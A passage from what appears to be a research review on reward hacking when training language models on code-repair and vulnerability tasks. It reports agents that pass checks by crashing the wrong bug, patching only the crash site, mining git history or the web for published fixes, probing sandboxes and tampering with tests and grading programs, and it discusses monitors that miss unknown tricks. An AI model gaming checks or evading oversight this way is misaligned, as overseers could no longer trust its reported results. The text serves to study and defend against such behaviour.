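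Even so, the HarfBuzz case alone contradicts the statement in *CyberFactory* that the check excludes incidental crashes. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on rollouts that met such criteria, and its CyberGym score rose from 29.6% to 58.1%. If 7% of passes were wrong bugs both before and after training, as in GLM-5.3's run, the correction would take about two points off the 28.5-point gain, which is too little to threaten the result. The correction would be larger if the policy learned to seek out wrong bugs that the check accepts, because the error rate would then grow with training.

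### Matching the crash report

Xiaomi, which developed MiMo-V2.6, removed the fixed version from its verifier. The verifier now accepts a PoC only if its crash matches the original sanitizer report in two text fields: the error type, such as a heap buffer overflow, and the topmost function on the call stack that belongs to the project. This comparison takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer, whereas Xiaomi found that a language model judge gave different verdicts on the same PoC across runs. Xiaomi also wrote each task description from the original report, so the description states the error type and the function in which the crash must occur.

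This rule handles both of the earlier examples correctly. It would reject the HarfBuzz file, which crashed in the wrong function, and it would accept the rawspeed input, which crashed in the right place, if the error type also matched. But a crash report records where the program failed, which may not be where the mistake is. Ding and Wu point out that one bug can cause crashes in several places and that two bugs can cause crashes in the same function.

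The same bug can cause different crashes. In mruby, a small interpreter for the Ruby language, GLM-5.3's input crashed in a different function from the one at the top of the original report, but both crashes came from the same stale pointer. Another program failed to reject negative lengths. In the original 32-bit run, a negative length became a huge number and the memory allocation failed. GLM-5.3's input instead caused an invalid size error in a copy operation, but the cause was the same missing check.

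Ding and Wu did not run Xiaomi's rule, but the crash details they report indicate what it would do:

| Input | Triggers the intended bug? | Differential check | Xiaomi's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarfBuzz file that crashes another parser | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| rawspeed image, after an incomplete fix | Yes | Rejects | Accepts |
| Negative length that causes a different error | Yes | Accepts | Rejects |
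| Different bug with the same error type in the same function | No | Accepts only if the fix also repairs it | Accepts |

The audit gives a rough idea of how often correct inputs crash differently from the original report. Of the 1,187 passing inputs that triggered the intended bug, 782 matched the report on error type and three functions. The other 405, about a third, needed a review, mostly because the crashes differed or a report was incomplete. Xiaomi's rule compares one function instead of three, so it would reject fewer of these. Xiaomi's task descriptions also name the function, so the policy can target that crash, and an input that crashes elsewhere fails the task as described even if it triggers the same bug.

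The last row of the table shows the more serious weakness for training. Many different bugs can cause a failure in a widely called function, and the rule rewards triggering any of them that produces the expected error there. Ding and Wu accept a matching crash only when the input has also passed the differential check. Requiring both would exclude some unrelated bugs, but it would bring back the rejections that incomplete fixes cause.

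### Paying for a wrong crash

Both rules give all-or-nothing rewards, so a policy learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded reward to avoid this problem. It trains a planner model to write a short strategy for reproducing a vulnerability, which a second, frozen model carries out. The planner receives 4.0 if the second model submits a valid input that causes no crash, 8.0 if the input causes the wrong crash, and 12.0 if it passes the differential check.

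Du and colleagues then take the logarithm of one plus the reward, which compresses the scale to 1.61, 2.20 and 2.57. A wrong crash now gets 86% of the reward for a success. Training then compares strategies in groups of eight. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose seven strategies lead to no crash and the eighth leads to a wrong crash. Leaving aside a small bonus for short strategies, the eighth gets a score of about 2.6. A full success would get about the same score, because dividing by the spread cancels the size of the gap. In a group like this, training reinforces a wrong crash as strongly as a right one. The higher reward for a success matters only when a group also contains partial results.

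The trained planner nevertheless produced fewer wrong crashes. Du and colleagues tested it on 200 held-out CyberGym tasks with each of three models carrying out its strategies, for 600 results in total. The untrained planner's results included 62 wrong crashes and 352 successes, while the trained planner's included 35 and 431. The whole decline in wrong crashes came from the two models not used in training. With GPT-5.4 mini, which carried out the strategies during training, wrong crashes went from 11 to 12. The counts include only the best of up to eight attempts, so a wrong crash followed by a success is not counted. They also use the differential check's definition of success.

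Partial credit has one advantage when the fix is incomplete. On three held-out tasks, even CyberGym's own solution crashed both versions. A pass-or-fail reward would give a correct answer zero on these tasks, while the graded reward gives it 8.0. But the graded reward also gives 8.0 for an unrelated crash, so it doesn't train the planner to favour the correct answer.

*CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) has a model plant a flaw in a working C or C++ project and uses the untouched project as the fixed version, instead of relying on a historical fix. The two builds differ only by the planted edit, so the fix is complete and includes no unrelated repairs. The project's own tests must still pass with the flaw in place, as they would with a real vulnerability that has escaped notice. A known input must trigger the flaw in the altered build but not in the original. In one of CyberForge's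 two pipelines, the verifier also requires the sanitizer to report the expected error at the expected place.

Only 1,034 of 16,172 attempts (6.4%) met these conditions. The most common failure was an input that never triggered the planted flaw. In a simplified, single-pass pipeline, 68.2% of the edits compiled and passed the project's tests, but none passed the full check. Lbath and colleagues found that the planted edits were about as localized as real vulnerability fixes, but this does not show that planted flaws are as hard to find or repair as natural ones.

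Models learned to write patches from the tasks by imitating successful rollouts, not through reinforcement learning. The strongest result was a rise from 58.0% to 72.7% on SEC-bench, a benchmark of vulnerability repairs. This result does not show how a policy would behave over many thousands of attempts to find ways past the check.

### Correct verdicts without evidence

Some security tasks involve no crash. In vulnerability detection, the policy reads a function and answers "vulnerable" or "safe", and the verifier compares the answer with a label. A policy can give the right answer for the wrong reason, or for no reason. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to investigate before answering. It can query a code property graph, which maps a program's structure, function calls and data flow. They tested it on pairs of the same function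 before and after repair, and counted a pair as correct only if the model classified both versions correctly.

When the reward depended on the verdict alone, the policy drifted towards answering "vulnerable". It gave that answer for both versions in 31.7% of pairs and classified 27.7% of pairs correctly. Li and colleagues' own reward also scores the evidence:

R = 0.6 × verdict + 0.2 × evidence + 0.2 × weakness class

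The verdict term is 1 or 0. The class term applies only when the policy correctly reports a function as vulnerable, and it gives half credit for a closely related type of weakness. For the evidence term, the policy must cite the points in the graph that support its answer, and the verifier compares them with those cited by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. If the stronger model cites four points and the policy cites five, with three in common, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.67. With a correct verdict and a wrong class, the total reward is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.67, or about 0.73. Under this reward, the policy called both versions vulnerable in 19.0% of pairs and got 37.8% of pairs right.

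Li and colleagues attribute the drift to a verdict-only reward's inability to distinguish a guess from an investigated answer. On matched pairs, answering "vulnerable" every time earns the reward half the time, the same as tossing a coin, so a guessing policy loses nothing by doing it. The verdict-only policy was still slightly better than the model it started from, which got 26.4% of pairs right. Adding the class term raised the share to 28.9%, and adding the evidence term raised it to 37.8%, by far the largest gain.

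The evidence term measures agreement with a stronger model, not whether the cited code proves the verdict. The policy therefore loses credit for valid evidence that the stronger model did not cite, and the stronger model's mistakes become part of the verifier. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by discarding the stronger model's investigations when the verdict is wrong or the cited points are too far from the repaired function.

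### Patches that only stop the crash

When the policy repairs a vulnerability, the verifier usually runs the known PoC on the patched program and then the project's tests. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch that passes may still leave the defect reachable by another path. The easiest way to stop a crash is often to add a check where the program failed.

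*PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) describes such a patch in mruby. The interpreter compiles a Ruby program into simpler instructions, which a second component executes. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler must pack them into an array, but a wrong constant made it skip this step for certain calls. The second component still read the arguments as an array and accessed memory it should not have. The developers corrected the constant. The agent instead added a check at the crash site that the value is an array. The PoC no longer crashed, so the patch passed, but other routines that read arguments remained vulnerable. If the first argument was itself an array, the program treated it as the whole argument list and silently computed a wrong answer.

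OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, edited a function on the crash's call stack in 81% of its SEC-bench patches. It did so in 64% of the 92 tasks where the developers had fixed the bug outside the stack.

Shen and colleagues built 213 repair tasks in which the correct fix lies outside the call stack, and tested 11 agents on them, judging each patch in stages. The three strongest agents stopped the original PoC in more than 97% of tasks. Their pass rates fell to 75–82% when the patch also had to withstand related crashing inputs from an automatic input generator. About half the patches survived the final stage, in which the patched program had to pass the project's tests and, on harmless inputs, end in the same state as a program with a manually audited reference fix. Across all 11 agents, checking patches against only the original PoC inflated the solve rate by a factor of 1.83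 on average.

Shen and colleagues chose tasks on which a patch at the crash site is likely to be wrong, so the factor is probably smaller for vulnerabilities in general. Comparing a patch's results with those of the reference fix can also reject a valid repair that handles an input differently. The same problem makes it hard to count wrong patches in ordinary coding tasks.

*DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) checks a patch without a reference fix by comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one on inputs that do not crash the vulnerable program. A good patch should change only what happens on the PoC, so any difference on a harmless input calls for a closer look. The main example comes from OpenSC, a set of smart card tools, where the vulnerable code converts a name into a number and uses it as an array index without checking that it is within bounds. The developers added the check.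 A wrong patch instead reversed a condition, which made the program reject every name it could read, valid or not. The PoC no longer crashed because the program never reached the array, and the project's tests passed because none of them covered this behaviour. But on any valid name, the vulnerable program creates a file and the patched one does not.

Sarker and Lahiri tested the idea on 385 patches, of which 134 were the developers' own and 251 changed the program's function. The existing checks detected 6% of the function-changing patches, and the comparison detected 64%. A version in which a language model proposes inputs that would reveal a difference, without running the program, detected 79%, but such a model can report differences that do not exist.

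The comparison cannot serve as a reward by itself, because developers sometimes change harmless behaviour on purpose. In another OpenSC repair, the vulnerable program ignored a certain error and continued running. The developers' patch removed the crash and also made the program stop and report the error. The comparison flags this patch even though it is correct. A verifier that gave zero reward for every difference would therefore penalize some good repairs. Sarker and Lahiri instead treat a difference as a reason for a developer to review the patch.

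Training a model to write secure code from scratch can also reward it for leaving out functionality, because a program that does nothing contains no vulnerabilities. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, measured this effect in earlier training methods. One of them, ProSec, raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's share of secure answers on one benchmark from 61.5% to 69.3%, but the model's score for working code fell from 54.3% to 25.7%.

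Their own reward gives 2 points if a trained model judges the code free of the target weakness and 1 point for correct formatting. It adds a length term, which is 1 if the code is about as long as the original model's answer to the same prompt and −2 if it is much shorter. The last term is the security points times the length term times one plus the code's structural similarity to that original answer. Empty code earns 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3. An insecure program of normal length earns 2, and a secure one with a similarity of 0.8 earns 7.6. Without the length and similarity terms, empty code would earn 3 points, as much as a secure, correctly formatted program.

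With this reward, the same coding model reached 69.4% for security and 56.5% for working code on that benchmark. On a second benchmark, which runs unit tests, security rose from 33.6% to 38.7%, but the score for working code fell from 60.2% to 56.1%. The length and similarity terms measure closeness to the original answer, so a policy can satisfy them by preserving a bug in that answer. Removing the similarity term lowered the score for working code by 5.6 points on average, but raised security by 2.0 points and the combined measure of code that is both secure and working by 0.5 points.

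## Passing by finding the published fix

A policy can also pass a sound verifier by finding and copying a correct patch. Most repair tasks come from public projects whose maintainers fixed the bug long ago, so the fix already exists somewhere. The copied patch earns full reward, and better tests cannot catch the copying because the patch is correct. Papers call this *solution leakage*. It rewards the policy for searching for fixes instead of repairing bugs, and searching does not help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

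### Where the answer turns up

The nearest place to find the published fix is the task's own repository. Developers usually build a task by copying a project's whole repository and resetting it to the commit before the fix. Git, the version-control system, stores each commit separately, and Gui explains that resetting the project or deleting a branch leaves the later commits in storage until a clean-up removes them. Those commits may include the fix.

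The same machine can contain other copies of the code. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents on a mixture of tasks, describes policies that copied the missing functions from leftover build files or from a second source directory. *MiMo-V2.6* points out that compiled files and build logs can also reveal the reference fix if developers built the project with it applied while preparing the task.

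The fix is usually online too, in the original pull request and in every later release of the software. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain describes an agent that found a web page listing a benchmark task's hidden tests and reference fix. Reviewers at NIST, the US standards agency, also found agents solving security challenges from old hacking competitions by looking up competitors' published walkthroughs, some of which contained the secret string that counts as the answer.

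When developers block one source of published fixes, the policy often looks for another. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) describe a training run at the AI company Poolside whose score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, while scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump. The policy was reading fixes from leftover history. After the team removed that history, agents looked for the projects on GitHub, and after the team blocked GitHub, they tried web archives and package registries.

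Searching for existing code is not always a shortcut. In a task to reconstruct an image-rendering program, one agent found a small published renderer that had inspired the target but was not a copy of it. Adams and colleagues don't consider this cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is part of an engineer's job.

### Shortcuts and pass rates

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, June 2026) reports how often such behaviour occurs in training and how often rollouts that show it pass. An automated reviewer labelled rollouts by the team's Qwen-Turbo model on its training tasks. The team had already removed later commits from the repositories and cut network access for tasks that did not need it. Of all rollouts, 59.99% passed.

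| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate | Difference from 59.99% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a solution artifact, such as the original patch | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |
| Looking up the fix in outside sources | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |
| Mining the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Shaping the patch to suit the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
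| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |
| Tampering with the grading program | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |

The Qwen Team conclude that cleaning the environments removed most of the advantage of the local shortcuts, while actively looking for the solution was still associated with success. That is plausible, but the table shows associations, which could differ a lot from the causal effects of the behaviours.

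The main reason is that policies tend to take shortcuts when they are stuck. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and a policy working honestly passes 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Suppose also that a shortcut adds 10 percentage points to the pass rate on either kind of task, and the policy uses it in 10% of easy rollouts and 40% of hard ones. The shortcut rollouts then pass 42% of the time and the honest ones 56%, so the shortcut appears to lower the pass rate even though it raises it on both kinds of task. This effect may explain part of the negative figures in the table.

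The positive figures could instead overstate the benefit of retrieval. A policy can retrieve a fix only if it has access to one, and the easiest fixes to find may belong to famous projects, which the model knows well and might have repaired anyway. The 12-point advantage is therefore not an estimate of what retrieval adds. Even if retrieval caused the whole advantage, it would add only about half a point to the overall pass rate, because retrieval is rare.

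Rare behaviour can still matter in training, because the algorithm compares attempts at the same task. If one attempt in eight finds the published fix and the other seven fail, that attempt gets all the credit. The table pools all tasks, so it does not show how often this happens.

### The history leak in SWE-Bench Pro

A cleaner way to measure the effect is to run the same model on the same tasks with and without a route to the published fix. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (2026), Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon did this for SWE-Bench Pro, whose public containers still held commits from after each task's starting point. They made a second set of containers with the same files but no later history, and ran each model five times on all 731 tasks.

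| Model | Original containers | Later history removed | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | 14.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 51.40% | 49.68% | 1.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 |

For 13 of the 17 models Gupta and colleagues compared, scores in the original and clean containers differed by less than 2 points, which is about the run-to-run noise. But those models had mostly not taken the fix from the version history. When the researchers added an instruction to check the version history before editing any file, Qwen3.6 27B rose to 66.81% in the original containers, 17 points above its score in the clean ones. A small drop in the table is therefore not evidence that a benchmark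 keeps models from finding the fix.

They also counted the tasks on which a passing run had displayed the exact commit containing the fix. The count was 5.33% of tasks for GPT-5.4, more than its 3.32-point drop, presumably because the model could have solved some of those tasks without the commit. It was 4.67% for Opus 4.6, less than its drop. The count is a lower bound, since an agent can also learn the answer from a neighbouring commit, a release branch or a commit message.

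Jain also blocked the web route. Cursor's stricter setup removes the repository's history before the agent starts, restores it for grading, and blocks network access except for package downloads. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. A separate model audited the Opus 4.8 rollouts without knowing which had passed, and found that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. Those rollouts account for about 55% of all tasks, but the stricter setup lowered Opus 4.8's score by only 14 points, so it could apparently have passed most of those tasks anyway, by solving them or by remembering the fix. Some of the drop may also come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

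The two studies disagree about Opus 4.6. Gupta and colleagues measured a drop of almost 7 points from removing history alone, while Jain measured a drop of less than 1 point from removing both history and most network access. The studies used different agent software and prompts, and Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt. For example, agents tried more shortcuts when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

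### Searching when there is nothing to find

In November 2026, Gui tested whether models look for the fix even when the environment does not contain it. The 20 tasks came from a private collection based on the Linux kernel, the video library FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The containers had no network access, no later commits and few installed packages, and the agent could read files but not change them. Nine models attempted each task three times.

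Gui sorted the searches by how far they strayed from ordinary work. The mildest was looking for later commits through normal version control or on the project's website. Next came digging through Git's internal storage for commits that no branch points to. The most serious was scanning the rest of the machine for the hidden tests or a newer copy of the code, or probing the limits of the sandbox. Gui counted ordinary browsing of the project's history as honest.

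Nearly every model searched, but some searched far more than others. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched on nine and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on six. Kimi K2.7 searched on one, a broken build, where checking the installed packages is part of the job. That was also the only task on which Gui recorded anything for Claude Opus 4.8. No model searched on two of the 20 tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a missing file-type label.

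A typical search began after an honest attempt had stalled. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was working on a timing bug in the Linux kernel when it reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a repository at an old commit and may leave the fix somewhere accessible. It checked the original copy of the repository, Git's storage, the network and the package cache, found nothing, and went back to planning its own repair.

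Gui reports that more models tended to search on harder tasks. However, Gui measures difficulty by how much a task's reward varied across attempts, which is as low when every attempt fails as when every attempt passes. The result therefore applies to tasks that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Some of the flagged behaviour may also be innocent. Gui accepts that checking installed packages was ordinary work on the broken build, but counts listing system libraries as a serious violation on other tasks, where an agent that couldn't compile anything may have had a legitimate reason to list them.

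### A learned habit?

Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer and still use it in environments that don't. The best support comes from a training run that Gui did not study. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers removed branches, tags and links to the online repository before training. In the later stages of reinforcement learning, the policy still began reconnecting to GitHub or downloading the project again to get the fix. The report attributes this to growing capability, but using the fix also earned reward. Gui's experiment cannot separate these causes because it tests finished models without comparing them to versions from before training.

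Another explanation is that the models have not been told the search is forbidden, since a standard task prompt does not rule it out. An engineer asked to fix a bug would normally check whether a newer release had already fixed it. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, tested this explanation at Nvidia with three open models on 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The same three models then read each rollout and judged by majority vote whether the agent had tried to obtain the solution.

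Under the standard prompt, the models tried to find the published fix in 58.7% to 91.0% of rollouts. Cutting the network barely changed that rate, but adding an instruction to work only from the supplied repository lowered it to between 9.4% and 14.2%. The instruction affected scores about as much as cutting the network did. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next passed 89.6% of tasks with the standard prompt and an open network, 76.9% with the network cut, and 76.9% with the network open and the added instruction.

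One paragraph of instructions mostly suppresses the searching, so the habit is not very deep. The two explanations are still compatible, since training could make searching the default and an instruction could override it. On DeepSWE, whose tasks engineers wrote from scratch, the same models searched in 55.5% to 89.1% of rollouts under the standard prompt, but at most 7.7% of rollouts passed with the help of what they found. Ludwig and colleagues, like Gui, therefore saw models keep searching where it rarely helps. However, a failed search takes only a few commands, and the agent cannot know beforehand that it will fail.

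Gui found Opus 4.8 almost free of the problem and concluded that recent Claude models no longer have it, but in Jain's audit the same model looked up the fix online in 57% of rollouts. Jain's agents could use the web and edit code, while Gui's could do neither, so the model's behaviour seems to depend on what it can access and what the prompt asks of it. GPT models also had smaller gaps than the newer Claude models in Jain's comparison, which suggests that developers' training methods matter as well as capability.

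Leaky environments probably strengthen the tendency to search for published fixes, since the behaviour grew during training in the Qwen run and was rewarded at Poolside. How much of the tendency they explain is unknown. To settle this, a study could train two copies of one model, one with leaks and one without, and count how often each searches in sealed environments, but none of these studies did so.

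### Cleaning the environment

The obvious remedy is to remove the published fix before training starts. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* team deleted build logs, leftover patches, compiled project files and caches, kept only the history up to the starting commit, cut off the network and told the policy not to retrieve existing solutions. Removing too much can break a task, so *One to More, More to One* keeps the version tags that precede the starting commit, which some projects use to set their version number during a build.

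Cutting off the network has a drawback too, because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. The Qwen3-Coder-Next developers therefore kept network access, blocked only commands that combined a link to a code repository with a network tool, and told the policy why. When they later read through rollouts, the behaviour had effectively disappeared.

The shortcut had disappeared, at least from the training environments. The same model's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell 14 points when Gupta and colleagues removed later commit history. The blocking rule dealt with online copies, and the developers had cleaned the local history in advance, so the policy may never have trained in an environment where it could read a later commit but would lose reward for doing so. Sealing an environment prevents a policy from being rewarded for a shortcut, but does not train it to avoid the shortcut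 when it is available.

Xiaomi also had an agent attack the environments before training. The agent received examples of earlier leaks, tried those, and looked for new ones. It found many that the team had neither seen in training nor removed in the first clean-up. The team kept fixing leaks and rerunning the agent until it found no working exploit in any environment. Exploits that the agent missed could remain, so Xiaomi kept auditing rollouts during training. It had also trained the model on examples in which the model notices its own attempt at a shortcut, explains the mistake and returns to the task.

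### Monitoring the rollouts

A monitor checks how the policy got its patch, which tests cannot do. The Qwen Team log every command, network request and opened file, and compare them with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request or looking up the commit that made the repair. They penalize the part of the rollout where a match occurs. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of rollouts, mainly ones that passed or triggered the monitor, and adds any new tricks that recur to the list.

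The team compared Qwen-Turbo trained with and without the monitor on three benchmarks. They call a pass "hacked" if the rollout triggered the monitor and "clean" otherwise, so the hacked and clean pass rates add up to the ordinary pass rate.

| Benchmark | Hacked passes, without → with monitor | Clean passes, without → with monitor | All passes, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35% → 0.70% | 36.49% → 64.98% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
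| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76% → 0.84% | 50.73% → 66.33% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.61% → 0.13% | 33.43% → 50.27% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 28.57% → 0.56% | 40.22% → 60.53% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

Hacked passes fell sharply on every benchmark. The 20-point rise in clean passes is harder to interpret because the comparison counts every hacked pass as a failure. The unmonitored policy might have solved many of those tasks if it had been unable to look up the answer, as Opus 4.8 apparently did. The ordinary pass rate fell by almost 8 points, so a developer who looked only at that rate would have preferred the policy that cheats. Measuring how much repair ability the monitor adds would require running both policies in a sealed environment.

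Xiaomi uses a grading agent to compare all the attempts at a task. If the agent confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, training sets that attempt's reward to zero before computing the group average. The share of rollouts with a confirmed hack stayed below 2% throughout training for both model sizes. Each training step uses about 25,000 rollouts, so 2% would still be about 500 per step.

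Neither figure measures how often the policy cheats, because the Qwen monitor supplies both the penalty and the score. A policy that learned a trick missing from the list would avoid the penalty and count as clean. Updating the list reduces this risk, but Adams and colleagues note that judges of this kind catch only the forms of cheating their designers know about. An audit by an independent monitor whose verdicts never affected training would be better evidence.

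Xiaomi's figure counts only confirmed reliance on an answer, so it leaves out searches that find nothing. In a well-cleaned environment, most searches fail. MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the smaller of the two models, still searched for answers on four of Gui's ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, which suggests that the tendency to search survived training even though the confirmed rate was below 2%.

The judges also make mistakes. When people checked the verdicts of Ludwig and colleagues' panel on one model, they agreed with 87.8% of its decisions about attempts and 82.3% of its decisions about successful attempts. With this many errors, a panel cannot distinguish a true rate of 0.5% from one of 3%. No such monitor can catch a fix that the policy writes from memory.

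## What training does with a flawed verifier

Weak tests, crash checks that accept the wrong bug, and leaked fixes all give a policy unearned reward. In some experiments this did almost no harm, and in others it destroyed the ability that training was meant to build. The verifier's error rate explains little of the difference. From their 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that it matters more whether the policy can find a verifier error and reproduce it. This is because of how the training algorithm assigns credit.

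### Credit within a group of eight

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm, the comparison with the group's average takes the form of an *advantage*, an attempt's reward minus that average:

A = r − mean(r)

An attempt is a sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. The update changes the probability of every token in the attempt by an amount that depends on the size of the advantage.

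Suppose the policy attempts a task eight times. One attempt is correct, one is a false positive, and six fail. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, so the correct program and the false positive each get an advantage of +0.75, and each failure gets −0.25. Training reinforces both programs equally. If the false positive is the only attempt that passes, the average is 0.125, so the wrong program gets +0.875 and the other seven attempts each get −0.125, including any that needed only a one-line fix.

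| Attempts that pass, out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Advantage of each pass, divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false positive | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 |
| One correct, one false positive | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 |
| Six correct, one false positive | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 |
| Seven correct, one false positive | 0 | – | 0 |

The last column applies to versions of the algorithm that also divide by the group's standard deviation. The division favours lone passes even more. A false positive that passes alone gets 17% more credit than one that shares the group with a correct program, and the division raises that to 53%.

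Training also does not remove a fault the verifier overlooks, because runs with and without the fault receive equal credit. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes a task in which an agent asks coworkers to pay their share of a dinner. The tests accept a run that sends one of the requests twice. Three published training methods compute their rewards from these tests, and all three would give that run the maximum reward. Training would not push a policy towards sending duplicates, but it would not correct a policy that already sent them.

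Flawed tests affect hard tasks the most, because correct attempts are rare and false positives make up a larger share of the rewarded attempts. Let p be the chance that an attempt solves the task, and q the chance that it produces a wrong program that passes the tests. False positives make up q / (p + q) of all rewarded attempts. The two tasks below have equally weak tests, with q at 5%.

| | Easy task (p = 60%) | Hard task (p = 2%) |
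|---|---|---|
| Rewarded attempts that are wrong | 8% | 71% |
| Groups of eight in which only wrong programs pass | 0.04% | 29% |
| Average advantage of a false positive | +0.31 | +0.81 |

On the hard task, 44% of groups contain at least one pass, and in two thirds of those groups every pass is wrong. Real hard tasks may be worse, because they often have faulty tests or instructions too. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team ran an internal model several times on each of a set of repair tasks. Badly specified tasks made up a much larger share of the tasks it never solved than of the tasks it usually solved. If the tests check for something that the instructions leave out, an honest attempt will usually fail, and a rare pass may well come from a shortcut.

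### Random errors and persistent errors

Two verifiers can each accept 5% of wrong programs but affect training differently. If a verifier's mistakes are random, any wrong program has a 5% chance of passing each time it appears. It earns an average reward of 0.05 while a correct program earns 1, so the correct program wins over many groups. If a verifier instead always accepts the same 5% of wrong programs and rejects the rest, the accepted ones earn 1 every time, and further training on those rewards will not separate them from correct programs.

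Random errors are easy to analyse. A correct attempt earns 1 minus the false negative rate on average, and a wrong attempt earns the false positive rate. The difference between the two, known as Youden's index, is the strength of the learning signal:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the training signal is 70% as strong as with an error-free verifier. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad and colleagues, 2026) models training as a competition between recurring ways of reasoning. When J is above zero, the incorrect ones die out, and noise mainly slows this down. When J is zero, training drifts without favoring correct or incorrect reasoning, and when J is below zero, incorrect reasoning takes over. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise, the outcome also changed at J = 0.

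In practice, random errors still reduce accuracy because training is finite. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests the theory on two small models learning school mathematics from a verifier with injected errors. Increasing the number of attempts per problem should have closed the accuracy gap with an error-free verifier, but the gap persisted. Tolerance for errors also varies between models. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards on 40% of the questions in a mathematics run, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still reached 72.02%, against 75.85% with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were inverted.

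Test suites make systematic errors. Barring flaky tests, the same program gets the same verdict every time, so the remainder formula in the digit-sum exercise always passes its three tests. Zhu and Kang imitated this in mathematics by putting the model's own wrong answers in the answer key. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers in the key were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A standard correction for random noise failed on these errors, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

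### Errors that one behaviour can trigger everywhere

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) added persistent errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was arithmetic with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the researchers could compute the true score alongside the one the policy was trained on. They trained two open models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, for 500 steps. With an accurate verifier, both improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

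| Error in the verifier | Effect on the true score |
|---|---|
| Flips some verdicts at random | Slower learning, similar final score |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final score |
| Rejects every answer written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
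| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to nearly zero |

False negatives mostly delayed learning because a policy can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to fool the language detector by repeating certain English words. False positives, by contrast, stopped learning. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, nearly every wrong answer was passing by about step 50, so nearly every group contained only passes and its advantages were all zero.

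Gupta and Joshi list a final score of 85.6% with an accurate verifier, 64.3% when the trigger word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". The policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened its answers with the word and then did the sum properly. The policy rewarded for "python" began to write code and make up its output. It answered −33.054 to the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, which is the average advantage that an accurate verifier would have given the attempts containing it. If two of four attempts are correct and the only one with the trigger is wrong, that attempt's true advantage is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, before any division by the standard deviation. They then trained models on many three-token triggers. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse, while common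 ones with a positive value stopped progress early. Rare triggers with a negative value disappeared during training and did no harm, but rare ones with a positive value spread because the policy learned them along with correct behaviour.

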